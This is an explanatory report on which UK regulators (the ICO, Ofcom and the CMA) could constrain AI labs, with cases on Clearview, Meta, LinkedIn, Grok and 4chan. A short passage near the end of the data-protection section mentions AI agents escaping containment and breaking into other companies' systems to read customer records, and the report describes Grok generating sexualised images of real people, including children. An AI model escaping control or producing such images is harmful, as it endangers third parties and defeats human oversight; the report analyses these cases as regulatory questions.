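The ICO accepts that developers can rely on legitimate interests to use data scraped from the web but says they face obstacles, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The ICO's consultation on generative AI*. One is showing that scraping is necessary, because a lab might be able to license data or collect it directly from people. Another is showing that the lab's interests aren't outweighed by those of the people whose data it uses, since most of them don't know the lab has their data and so can't object.

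Information about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other subjects has extra protection. A lab needs a further justification for using this "special category" data, and Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the permitted ones fits model development neatly. One covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but a web page about someone's illness may come from a relative or a newspaper. Filters remove only some special category data.

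The EU's data protection regulators have proposed in draft guidelines that accidental collection might sometimes fall outside the prohibition if, among other conditions, the processing resembles what a search engine does. The ICO had warned developers in 2024 not to assume that court rulings about search engines also cover generative AI.

Any lab that trains on web text may be breaking British law to some extent. The data protection regulator, the ICO, came close to saying so in October 2026, when it acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with the law and said it was raising the problem with the government, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. In theory, this gives the regulator grounds to act against almost every frontier lab, but it would struggle to explain why it had singled one out.

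### Clearview and companies with no British office

The UK GDPR applies to a company with an office or other establishment in Britain when it processes personal data "in the context of" that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. It also applies to a company with no British establishment if the company uses data about people in the UK in connection with offering them goods or services, or with monitoring their behaviour there.

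A foreign lab with British customers is plainly offering them a service, so the law covers what they type into its chatbot. It is less clear whether the law covers people who appear in the training data but have never used the chatbot, because the lab could argue that it doesn't offer them a service or monitor anyone.

The leading British case on foreign companies concerns Clearview AI, an American firm that scraped more than 20 billion images from the web and social media. Its customers upload a photograph of a face and get back matching pictures, with links to where they appeared. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice ordering it to stop collecting and using British residents' data and to delete what it had. Clearview had no British office and, by then, no British customers.

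Clearview appealed, so it did not have to obey the notice in the meantime. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal overturned both the fine and the notice. It reasoned that Clearview served foreign police and security agencies, whose work lay outside the law's scope. Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that a private company does not escape the law by selling to foreign governments, and that monitoring can include automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use. It sent the rest of Clearview's appeal back to the First-tier Tribunal.

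The Clearview ruling helps the ICO against any foreign company that scrapes data about British people, but a lab could still argue that its case is different. Clearview built its database so that customers could look up individuals. A lab that trains a chatbot on the same web pages is not normally trying to track anyone, although this argument is weaker if the chatbot is good at compiling profiles of private people.

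The case also shows how slow a formal order can be. More than three years after the notice, the courts had decided only that the law applied. Clearview had stopped serving British customers before the notice, so the order did not cause that change.

### Enforcement notices

Under Part 6 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can give an enforcement notice to an organisation that has broken or is breaking certain data protection rules. These include the principles of lawful and fair processing, people's rights over their data, and the duties to keep data secure and assess risks. The recipient can be a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf.

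Google names Google LLC as the controller for its British users, so the ICO could send a notice about Gemini to the American company. It might also send one to DeepMind Technologies if the British company helped decide what data to use or processed the data for Google.

A notice can require the recipient to take or refrain from specified steps. The Act expressly allows a ban on all processing of personal data. The ICO can also limit the ban to certain types of data, certain purposes or manners of processing, or certain times. For instance, it could forbid a lab to use British children's social media posts to train generative models. Data protection law does not cover a training run that uses no personal data, so the ICO could not ban all training.

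The ICO has to consider whether the breach has caused or is likely to cause anyone damage or distress. It can impose only requirements that it considers appropriate for remedying the breach.

A company normally has 28 days to appeal against a notice to the First-tier Tribunal, and the ICO can't make it comply before that time is up. If the company appeals, it need not comply with the disputed requirements until the appeal ends. A lab could therefore finish a three-month training run while its appeal was pending.

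The ICO can avoid this delay by stating in the notice that the company needs to comply urgently, and why. It must then give the company at least 24 hours to comply, but an appeal no longer automatically suspends the order. The company can ask a court to cancel the statement of urgency or allow more time. The ICO would need evidence of a breach before it could use this procedure. No frontier lab has publicly tested it.

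Ignoring an enforcement notice is not a crime, but the ICO can fine a company for it as well as for the original breach. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under its fining guidance, the ICO counts the turnover of the whole economic group, including a parent that controls the company at fault. The maximum for a breach by DeepMind Technologies could therefore be 4% of Alphabet's revenue, about $14 billion on the 2024 figure, compared with a fixed fine of about £66 million under the NSI Act.

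People whose rights a lab has infringed can also ask a court to order the lab to comply with data protection law. Disobeying that order could be contempt of court.

### What the 2025 Act changed

The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) says that most of the Act's data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. The ICO can now make a company commission an outside report on a matter under investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner*. It can also require a company's current and former staff to attend interviews and answer questions. If the ICO suspected a breach, it could question a DeepMind researcher in London about what went into a training dataset.

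The Act also made some things easier for labs by adding to the UK GDPR a definition of scientific research that includes privately funded commercial work, as the ICO's *Data protection* (2025) notes. A lab could argue that developing a model is scientific research. If that argument succeeded, some of the rules on reusing data and informing people would be relaxed, but the lab would still need a lawful basis such as legitimate interests.

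The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) describes a new framework of duties for the regulator, whose main objective is to protect personal data and promote trust in how organisations use it. The regulator must also consider innovation, competition, public security and national security where they are relevant. A lab could cite innovation against a notice and ministers could cite security in favour of one, but neither consideration lets the regulator act unless there has been a breach of data protection law.

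### The pauses at Meta and LinkedIn

In spring 2024 Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in Britain and the EU that it would start training AI on their public posts that June. The ICO and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, both asked it to pause. Meta paused on 14 June, though neither regulator had issued an order. Because the two requests came at about the same time, it is impossible to say how much the British one mattered.

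Three months later Meta announced that it would go ahead in Britain, with a simpler objection form and clearer notices. It would not use private messages or under-18s' accounts. The ICO said it had not approved the plan and that Meta had to make sure it complied.

In September 2024 LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, suspended training on its British users' data within days of the practice becoming public. The ICO had raised concerns but again made no order. LinkedIn resumed in November 2025, using the data of adults in Britain unless they opted out.

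The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credits the regulator's engagement with changes at Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft, including stopping data processing until companies could meet their legal obligations. This fairly describes what happened to British users' posts, but the ICO had delayed Meta's use of only one source of data, and the company's AI development continued without it. Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest model up to then, in July 2024, during the pause.

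The ICO has since used the same approach with most of the industry. According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, it began supervising 11 developers in 2025, choosing them for their risk of breaking the rules, their British market share and their use of higher-risk data. By October 2026 ten of them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had made or promised changes. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at different stages of building a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with no known British office, was among the ten, so informal pressure can influence companies that might be very hard to fine.

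These were improvements to notices, objection procedures and safeguards. No company is publicly known to have stopped a training run because of them.

### Snap and Grok

The ICO came closest to a formal order against a generative AI product in a case about Snap's chatbot, My AI. In October 2023 it issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over a possible failure to properly assess the chatbot's privacy risks, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A preliminary notice is a non-binding warning. If the ICO had made it final, Snap might have had to withdraw My AI from Britain until it produced an adequate assessment.

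The threat of an order led Snap to improve its assessment, but Snap kept the chatbot running. In May 2024 the ICO concluded that the revised assessment complied with the law and closed the case without a final notice. My AI ran on OpenAI's technology, but the case did not concern how OpenAI had trained its models.

The eleventh developer in the ICO's supervision programme was xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The ICO contacted X and xAI on 7 January 2026 after reports that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). On 3 February, it opened formal investigations into X's Irish company and xAI's American one (ICO, 2026). Its supervision of xAI has been on hold since then.

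Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* identifies two main legal questions: whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok. The second could lead to an order about the model's design as well as the data behind it. The investigation was still under way on 8 October, and no outcome had surfaced by early December. X had restricted Grok's image editing in January, before the formal investigation began, so an ICO order did not cause that change.

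Ireland's regulator has got further with X on training. In August 2024 it asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X using EU users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend this, and made the commitment permanent the following month. In November 2026 X suspended training on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, after a request from the regulator, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. Going to court evidently helped in 2024, but X kept developing Grok with other data.

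### Could the ICO order a lab to delete a model?

The Data Protection Act 2018 does not mention deleting AI models. Section 151 covers notices that require a company to correct or erase personal data, so whether the regulator can order a model's deletion depends largely on whether the model's weights contain such data.

The ICO has long held that AI models can contain personal data. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data, such as email signatures and passwords, from models. The EU's regulators said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting that data out of it is insignificant, which a regulator has to judge case by case. Hamburg's data protection regulator had taken a different view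 earlier that year, arguing that large language models do not store personal data because their weights record statistical relationships between fragments of words.

If the weights contain personal data that the lab had no right to use, keeping them is itself unlawful processing. Nobody has a reliable way to remove one person's data from a finished model, and Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts this. The ICO could therefore argue that the lab must delete the model and train a new one without the data.

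The lab would answer that deleting the model goes far beyond remedying the breach. It could instead filter the chatbot's answers or train the model to refuse requests for private information. These methods leave traces of the data in the weights, but they may prevent most of the harm. A tribunal would probably prefer them to destroying a general-purpose model just because a small part of its training data was unlawful.

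Deletion would be easier to justify for a face recognition system built almost entirely from unlawfully obtained photographs. In a similar case, settled in 2021, the American consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

Even if a deletion order were lawful, the ICO would need the company's cooperation to check every copy in an American data centre. It could do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published. Section 151 lets the ICO make a company tell recipients of personal data, where reasonably practicable, that it has erased the data, but anonymous downloaders would be hard to find.

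### What if a lab drops British data and carries on?

Social media companies can usually exclude British users' posts because they know which country each account belongs to. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so a company with users everywhere would lose little training data. Meta and LinkedIn could keep training on Americans' data while they paused training on British users' data.

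Excluding British people from scraped web pages is much harder, because a website's address doesn't show where the people it mentions live. A lab could remove pages from British web addresses and known British names, but it would miss many people, such as someone in Leeds mentioned on an American website, and discard a lot of harmless text.

For Google, excluding British people from the training data might not be enough to avoid the UK GDPR. The rule for companies with a British establishment applies wherever the people in the data live. If DeepMind's staff in London help to choose the data or design the run, Google LLC may be processing the data in the context of their work, and the UK GDPR would then protect the Americans in the dataset as well. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that selling advertisements through a Spanish subsidiary was enough to bring Google's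 American search engine under Spanish data protection law.

The ICO could therefore claim power over any personal data used in a Gemini training run, wherever in the world it came from. Google would object that its London staff only gave technical advice, and that a British regulator has little reason to protect an Ohio resident whose data is processed in Ohio. The ICO has never publicly made such a claim against a lab, and its requests to Meta and LinkedIn concerned British users.

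A company can also leave the British market. When Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks but kept operating elsewhere. It restored access in Italy after adding privacy notices and ways to object.

### Slowing a dangerous training run

Suppose ministers fear that a model in training will be extremely good at hacking, and the lab is training it partly on web pages that mention millions of people. Ministers can't order the ICO to act, because it is independent of them, but they can send it evidence. To act, the ICO would have to find a privacy breach and choose a remedy that fitted it. Under the *Padfield* principle, it could not invent a privacy concern to stop a model it considered dangerous for other reasons.

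If there was a serious breach, an urgent ban on using any personal data could badly disrupt a lab's training run. Almost any news article names somebody, so the lab could not comply just by deleting a few files. It would have to stop the run and rebuild its dataset, which might take months, or risk a very large fine. Few other British powers could interfere so directly with training.

But a ban that broad would be hard to defend, because the lab's competitors use much the same data and the ICO has been negotiating with them for two years. The ICO also says its approach will stay "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". A narrower order, for example to remove health information or improve the objection form, would be easier to defend but delay the lab much less.

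Data protection law could also have the least effect on the stage of training that does most to teach a model to hack. Labs use web text mostly early in training. Later, they often improve a model's abilities by having it attempt programming and mathematics problems and rewarding success, which requires little personal data.

Privacy and AI safety overlap more when AI agents escape. After the incidents of summer 2026, the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). If an agent breaks into another company's systems and reads its customer records, the lab may have failed in its duties to protect personal data and build in safeguards. The ICO could order the lab to stop running agents that can reach personal data until it contains them properly. The lab would then have to fix the same weakness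 that worried ministers, though it could keep training agents on isolated computers with invented data.

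## Can an AI service be blocked under the Online Safety Act?

A court can order internet providers to block an AI service in Britain if Ofcom applies for the order. Ofcom can apply only if the Online Safety Act 2023 covers the service and the company behind it is breaking the Act's rules. There is no public sign that Ofcom has applied for such an order against any service. A lab whose service was blocked could still train models, because the Act regulates the services people use in Britain, not how companies develop them.

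### Which AI services does the Act cover?

Parliament passed the Act in October 2023, after several years of debate that mostly concerned social media. The Act has no separate category for chatbots, so it covers an AI service only if the service does at least one of these things:

- lets users share content with each other
- searches more than one website or database
- publishes pornographic content, including content that it generates

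The Act can apply to a company with no office in Britain if its service has a significant number of British users or treats Britain as a target market.

Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that only interacts with one user at a time, answers without searching and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. It generally covers an image made without an internet search only if the image is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot.

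ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all search the web, so the Act probably covers each of them at least in part. If a chatbot finds instructions for making a nerve agent on the web and gives them to a user, the provider's duties about illegal search content could apply, but they would not apply if it gave the same instructions from what it learned in training.

### The power to bring in other chatbots

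In March 2026, the government accepted that the Act applied unevenly. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) said that AI services were unregulated if they drew answers only from their own model and did not let users share content. The two ministers proposed a power to fill this gap, and Parliament included it in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law at the end of April.

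Ministers can now make regulations that amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The power covers "AI services". Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes these as internet services that can produce AI-generated content, in whole or in part, which includes every public chatbot.

While the bill was before Parliament, Tech Policy Press's *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reported that ministers would be able to change any provision of the Online Safety Act for this purpose, and quoted a critic who objected to such wide powers. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argued that chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would further complicate an Act that was already too prescriptive.

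The power can be used only to deal with illegal content, so it is narrower than its wording suggests. The Act's list of terrorism offences includes giving instruction in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so regulations might require a lab to stop its chatbot from doing that. The regulations would have to deal with the fact that most crimes depend on someone's intentions, and a chatbot is not a person. Ministers would find it much harder to use the power against a model just because it was good at hacking, since that is an ability rather than content.

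In May, Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicted that the government would bring in the chatbot rules through secondary legislation. No regulations had appeared by early December, so Ofcom still can't ask a court to block a chatbot that falls outside the original Act.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the 2026 Act makes it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot. The Lords voted for such an offence on 18 March, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* predicted that the government would oppose it in the Commons because ministers preferred regulation. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, however, lists a chatbot offence among the Act's measures. According to Westminster Brief, the minister, Narayan, mentioned only the power to regulate chatbots when later describing the Act's effect on them to MPs. The broad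 offence the Lords voted for therefore probably did not survive, but a lab would need to check the Act itself to be sure.

### How Ofcom would get a service blocked

Ofcom calls the court orders business disruption measures. There are two main kinds:

| Order | Who has to act | What they might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Service restriction order | Companies that support or promote the service, such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines | Stop processing its payments, supplying its advertisements or listing it |
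| Access restriction order | Companies that control access to the service, such as internet providers and app stores | Block the website or remove the app for British users |

Ofcom normally has to establish a breach before it can go to court. It gathers evidence, issues a provisional notice of contravention, considers the company's response and makes a final decision. It can then tell the company what to change and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If the company doesn't comply and the breach continues, Ofcom can apply to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. It can apply before a final decision if the company would probably ignore one, or if the risk of harm to people in the UK justifies acting sooner.

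Service restriction orders under section 144 of the Online Safety Act 2023 can bind any business that provides an "ancillary service", which includes anything that directly or indirectly helps to provide the regulated service. That wording might allow a court to order a cloud company to stop running a lab's chatbot for British users. The court could not properly order the company to stop a training run on the same chips, because the run is not part of the service those users receive.

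To obtain an access restriction order under section 146 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom must show that a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or would probably be insufficient. A free chatbot with no advertising would be a good candidate for blocking without first seeking a service restriction order, since a court would have no payments to cut off.

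The court can make either kind of order only if it is satisfied that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. It must also consider the rights of the company, the businesses that would have to carry out the order, and the service's British users. Ofcom describes this as a high bar and says it is unlikely to apply for blocks routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

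Interim orders are meant for urgent cases. Ofcom must show that the company is probably breaking the rules and that the likely harm is too severe to wait for the investigation to end. An interim order may not save much time, though. Ofcom's head of online safety told a Lords committee in a letter that proving a likely breach takes about as much evidence as getting a full order, and that any court-led process will not be especially fast (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*).

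### The suicide forum that blocked itself

Ofcom came closest to applying for a block in the case of a suicide forum that reports have linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. In May 2026 it fined the forum's American provider £950,000 and warned that it was preparing to go to court (Ofcom, 2026). The forum then closed a gap in its geoblock, a filter that turns away visitors with British internet addresses.

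Most people in Britain could no longer open the site, so Ofcom could not show the court a continuing breach. Neither the unpaid fine nor the possibility that the forum would later remove the geoblock changed this. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum did so, but found that the Act did not allow one.

A lab could avoid a court order in the same way, by withdrawing its chatbot from Britain first. British users would lose the chatbot either way, but the lab would decide when to bring it back.

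Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for pre-emptive orders and for orders based solely on unpaid fines, easing the test for interim orders, and giving Ofcom a new power to order urgent changes without going to court. Parliament would have to amend the Act to allow any of these. In the legal commentary *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Graham Smith (2026) is sceptical of complaints about delay, arguing that a regulator with powers this broad needs procedural safeguards, and that a scheme requiring Ofcom to consult on dozens of documents was always going to take years.

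### Grok

Ofcom's most important AI case concerns xAI's chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. In late 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok produced realistic sexualised images of women and children, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes, and many circulated on X.

Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics analysed images using 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds later told the Commons that Grok had produced more than 3 million sexualised images, and that AISI's testing before release had not prevented this.

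Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it four days to explain. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risks properly, protected British users from illegal images and taken those images down quickly. Meanwhile Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said Ofcom would have the government's full support if it decided to block X. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told Labour MPs that if X could not control Grok, the government would. Neither could have ordered a block, because only Ofcom can apply to the court for one.

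X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. By 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. British pressure may well have helped, though Indonesia and Malaysia had by then blocked Grok altogether. Reuters reported that, despite the restrictions, Grok still generated sexualised images when prompted, even when users said the people in them had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

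Grok also has its own website and app, which the Act covers less fully. Ofcom could investigate X because its users could see images that others had made with Grok. It could not investigate xAI for creating illegal images through the standalone service, so it considered only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Ofcom's powers over identical images could therefore depend on which version of Grok the user had opened. The data protection regulator could investigate xAI directly.

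In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties about illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that people could view pornography through some accounts without verifying their age, but X fixed this, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the child protection duties for the time being.

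By mid-October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

### 4chan's refusal to pay

X has responded to Ofcom's questions, but 4chan, an American message board, has mostly refused to cooperate. Ofcom decided that the Act applied to 4chan partly because of what the site had told advertisers. According to the American court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and said that over 7% of its users were British, which would be roughly 1.4 million people.

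In April 2025 Ofcom demanded to see 4chan's assessment of the risk of illegal content. 4chan did not provide it, and Ofcom fined the site £20,000 that October, plus daily penalties that eventually totalled £6,000. In March 2026 it added £520,000 in new fines. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) explains that most of this was for having no age checks. 4chan refused to pay, and Ofcom warned that it could add £500 a day until June, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*.

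4chan also sued Ofcom in Washington, together with the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from being sued. He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights or whether an American court would make 4chan pay.

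Ofcom won the case, but the ruling left it little prospect of collecting the money. Contreras noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. In October, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts obstructed enforcement, Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it could not recover some fines.

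*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne (2026), treats that as an admission of defeat. This goes too far, because Ofcom may still be able to block the site. There is no public sign that 4chan has introduced age checks or shut out British users, so Ofcom appears to have the continuing breach that it lacked against the suicide forum. Byrne says that 4chan has already accepted the possible consequences of a block. He also says that Parliament rejected interim blocking powers, but the Online Safety Act 2023 provides for interim orders against supporting businesses in section 145 and for interim blocks in section 147, and Ofcom is asking for an easier test.

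Most of the providers Ofcom has fined, including 4chan, have not paid. By October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines, totalling more than £7 million, to 11 providers. Griffiths told the Lords committee that only two had paid, and that their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

A frontier lab with a London office would find it harder to ignore Ofcom. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a judgment in a British court and send bailiffs to seize them. Ofcom would still have to find assets belonging to the company it had fined, which might be the American parent rather than the British subsidiary. A lab that wanted to resist would also be more likely to go to court. Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's demands for data about their content moderation in the High Court and lost in October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*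 (2026) reports.

Ofcom makes those demands under its power to require any information it needs for its online safety work, and ignoring one is a crime. If the Act covers a lab's chatbot, Ofcom could require the lab to hand over documents about the risk of illegal content, including test results, which AISI can only request. Ofcom could not use the power to investigate whether an unreleased model might escape human control.

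### What a block would do to a lab

Suppose ministers have brought all chatbots into the Act, and a lab's chatbot keeps giving British users illegal content after a final decision from Ofcom. The court makes an access restriction order. Internet providers block the chatbot's website, and Apple and Google remove its app from their British app stores. The lab loses most of its British users and their subscription revenue.

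None of this would interrupt a training run in Ohio or stop the lab's researchers from using the model internally. If the lab had not released the model, Ofcom would have no service to regulate or block.

Many businesses reach the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to it. The Act does not deal specifically with APIs. An API that serves only businesses is probably not a regulated service, and it normally has a different web address from the public chatbot, so a block on the chatbot would not necessarily affect it. Companies can also use many models through cloud platforms such as Microsoft's or Amazon's. Ofcom could regulate a British company that used an API to run its own public chatbot, provided the chatbot fell within the Act, but Ofcom would have to bring a separate case.

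Blocking Google would raise further problems. The Gemini app is only one way people use Gemini models, which also write answers at the top of Google's search results. A court would be very unlikely to block Google Search because of a breach in the Gemini app. It could block the app alone, which would require Google to remove it from its own app store.

The Act's purpose also limits its usefulness to ministers who are worried about a model's abilities. Ofcom, like the data protection regulator, is independent of ministers and can act only on a breach of the rules it enforces. If the chatbot reliably blocked illegal content, Ofcom would have no grounds to apply for a court order, even if the underlying model was very good at hacking.

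### VPNs and the cost to British organisations

People can get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their internet traffic through a server in another country. When the Act's age checks for pornography took effect in July 2025, VPN apps rose to the top of Britain's download charts. Ofcom accepts that geoblocks don't stop people who use VPNs.

A block would still reduce use considerably, because many people would switch to another chatbot rather than use a VPN. A cooperative lab could make the block more effective by refusing accounts with British phone numbers or payment cards. Large organisations would be less likely than individuals to use a VPN, since their lawyers would worry about breaking the lab's terms or undermining a court order.

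Organisations that relied on the chatbot would therefore suffer much of the disruption. A small law firm that used it through a website might lose its saved work and have to retrain staff on a rival product, while a larger firm with API access might notice no change. A hospital that used the blocked service to summarise patient records would need a replacement at once. Anthropic's British customers experienced some of this disruption during the American order of June 2026.

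The court would have to weigh these losses when deciding whether a block was proportionate. It could reduce them by delaying the order or limiting it to the part of the service that caused the harm. But if the order did not affect a lab's business customers, the lab would lose less British revenue and so have less reason to comply.

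## What can the competition regulator require of Google's AI?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can write binding rules for a single company, and has already done so for the AI answers in Google's search engine. Since 3 December 2026, Google has had to let website owners keep their pages out of those answers and out of some AI training. But the CMA's rules must serve competition and consumer choice, so it could not use them to stop Google from training a dangerous model.

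### Strategic market status

The CMA's powers over the largest technology companies come from Part 1 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which took effect in January 2025. Before it can use most of them, it must designate a company as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular "digital activity", such as running a search engine. The Act sets four conditions:

1. The activity has a link to the UK, such as a significant number of British users.
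2. The company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity. The CMA must look at least five years ahead when it assesses this.
3. The company's position is strategically significant, for example because of its size or because many other businesses use its service.
4. The company's group has a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

The CMA has nine months to investigate and must consult the public. A designation lasts five years.

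A designation of strategic market status (SMS) covers only a particular activity of a company. Google has SMS in search, but not in AI development. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic for any activity. Even if a lab's turnover was high enough, the CMA would struggle to show that the lab's market power was entrenched while the leading labs kept overtaking each other.

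### What the CMA can order

| Tool | When the CMA can use it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct requirement | It would be proportionate for one of three objectives | No fixed time, but the CMA must consult the public first |
| Pro-competition order | Something about the designated activity is harming competition | Up to nine months to investigate, then normally up to four to make the order |
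| Enforcement order | The company has breached a conduct requirement | Up to six months to investigate |
| Interim enforcement order | The CMA is investigating a suspected breach and needs to act sooner | Possibly days |

The three objectives of a conduct requirement are fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency. Fair dealing means the company treats users fairly and on reasonable terms. Open choices means users can choose freely between its products and other companies'. Trust and transparency means users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether to use it.

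A conduct requirement must also be one of 13 permitted types. The CMA can, for example, require a company to trade on fair terms or explain its service clearly. It can also forbid the company from favouring its own products, using data unfairly or preventing its service from working with rivals' products.

A pro-competition order can go further, because it can cover the company's conduct outside the designated activity. It can include anything the CMA could order after a general market investigation, such as the sale of part of a business. In theory, the CMA could make Google sell an AI business that was harming competition in search, but the new owner could carry on training models.

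The CMA can make an interim order to protect the public interest, which may include safety, but only if it already suspects that the company has breached a conduct requirement, and no conduct requirement forbids dangerous AI research.

The maximum fine for breaching a requirement is 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, or about $35 billion for Alphabet on its 2024 revenue. That is twice the maximum fixed fine for Alphabet under the NSI Act. If the company disobeys an order, the CMA can also fine it up to 5% of daily turnover, or about $48 million, for each day it fails to comply. The CMA can also ask a court to enforce the order, and people who lose money because of a breach can sue.

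A company can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review a requirement, but it must normally comply in the meantime, unlike a lab appealing against an ordinary data protection notice.

### Google's designations

The CMA began investigating Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated it on 10 October, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services*. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation* that the CMA found people in Britain used Google for more than 90% of their online searches.

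The designation covers two AI products. AI Overviews are the written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and AI Mode lets people search by having a conversation. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep this under review because the market was changing.

Publishers had wanted Gemini included, but Tobitt reports that the CMA considered its use for search-like purposes very low. The CMA instead treated Gemini as a user of Google's search service, according to Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*. In June 2026 the CMA still placed Gemini outside general search, and no later change had surfaced by early December.

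The reasons for leaving Gemini out may be getting weaker. In September 2026 the CMA proposed letting AI assistants appear alongside search engines on a screen where people choose their default. If the CMA thinks people can use an assistant instead of a search engine, it will find it harder to treat Gemini as a separate activity. Google could reply that its power in search does not give it the same power among assistants. The CMA could add Gemini by revising its decision if the designated activity stayed substantially the same. Otherwise it would need another investigation.

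On 22 October 2025 the CMA also designated Google and Apple in mobile platforms. In April 2026 it published Google's commitments on how Google reviews apps, ranks them and uses data (CMA, *Google's mobile platform*). The CMA could later make Google give rival assistants the same access to Android phones' features that Gemini has. That might help a competing lab win users, but it would not make either company's models safer.

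### Publishers' control over AI answers

Google's crawler, Googlebot, collects web pages for its search engine. Google also uses those pages in AI, so a newspaper that wanted to appear in search results had limited control over whether Google used its articles in AI answers.

The CMA proposed four conduct requirements in January 2026 and imposed the one for publishers on 3 June. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding. Training includes fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular job). Grounding means looking up pages while answering a question and basing the answer on them.

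Google must not rank publishers lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also tell publishers how people interact with their content in AI answers, credit sources clearly and accurately, and explain how it checks that the answers are factual.

Most of this took effect on 3 December. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in search.

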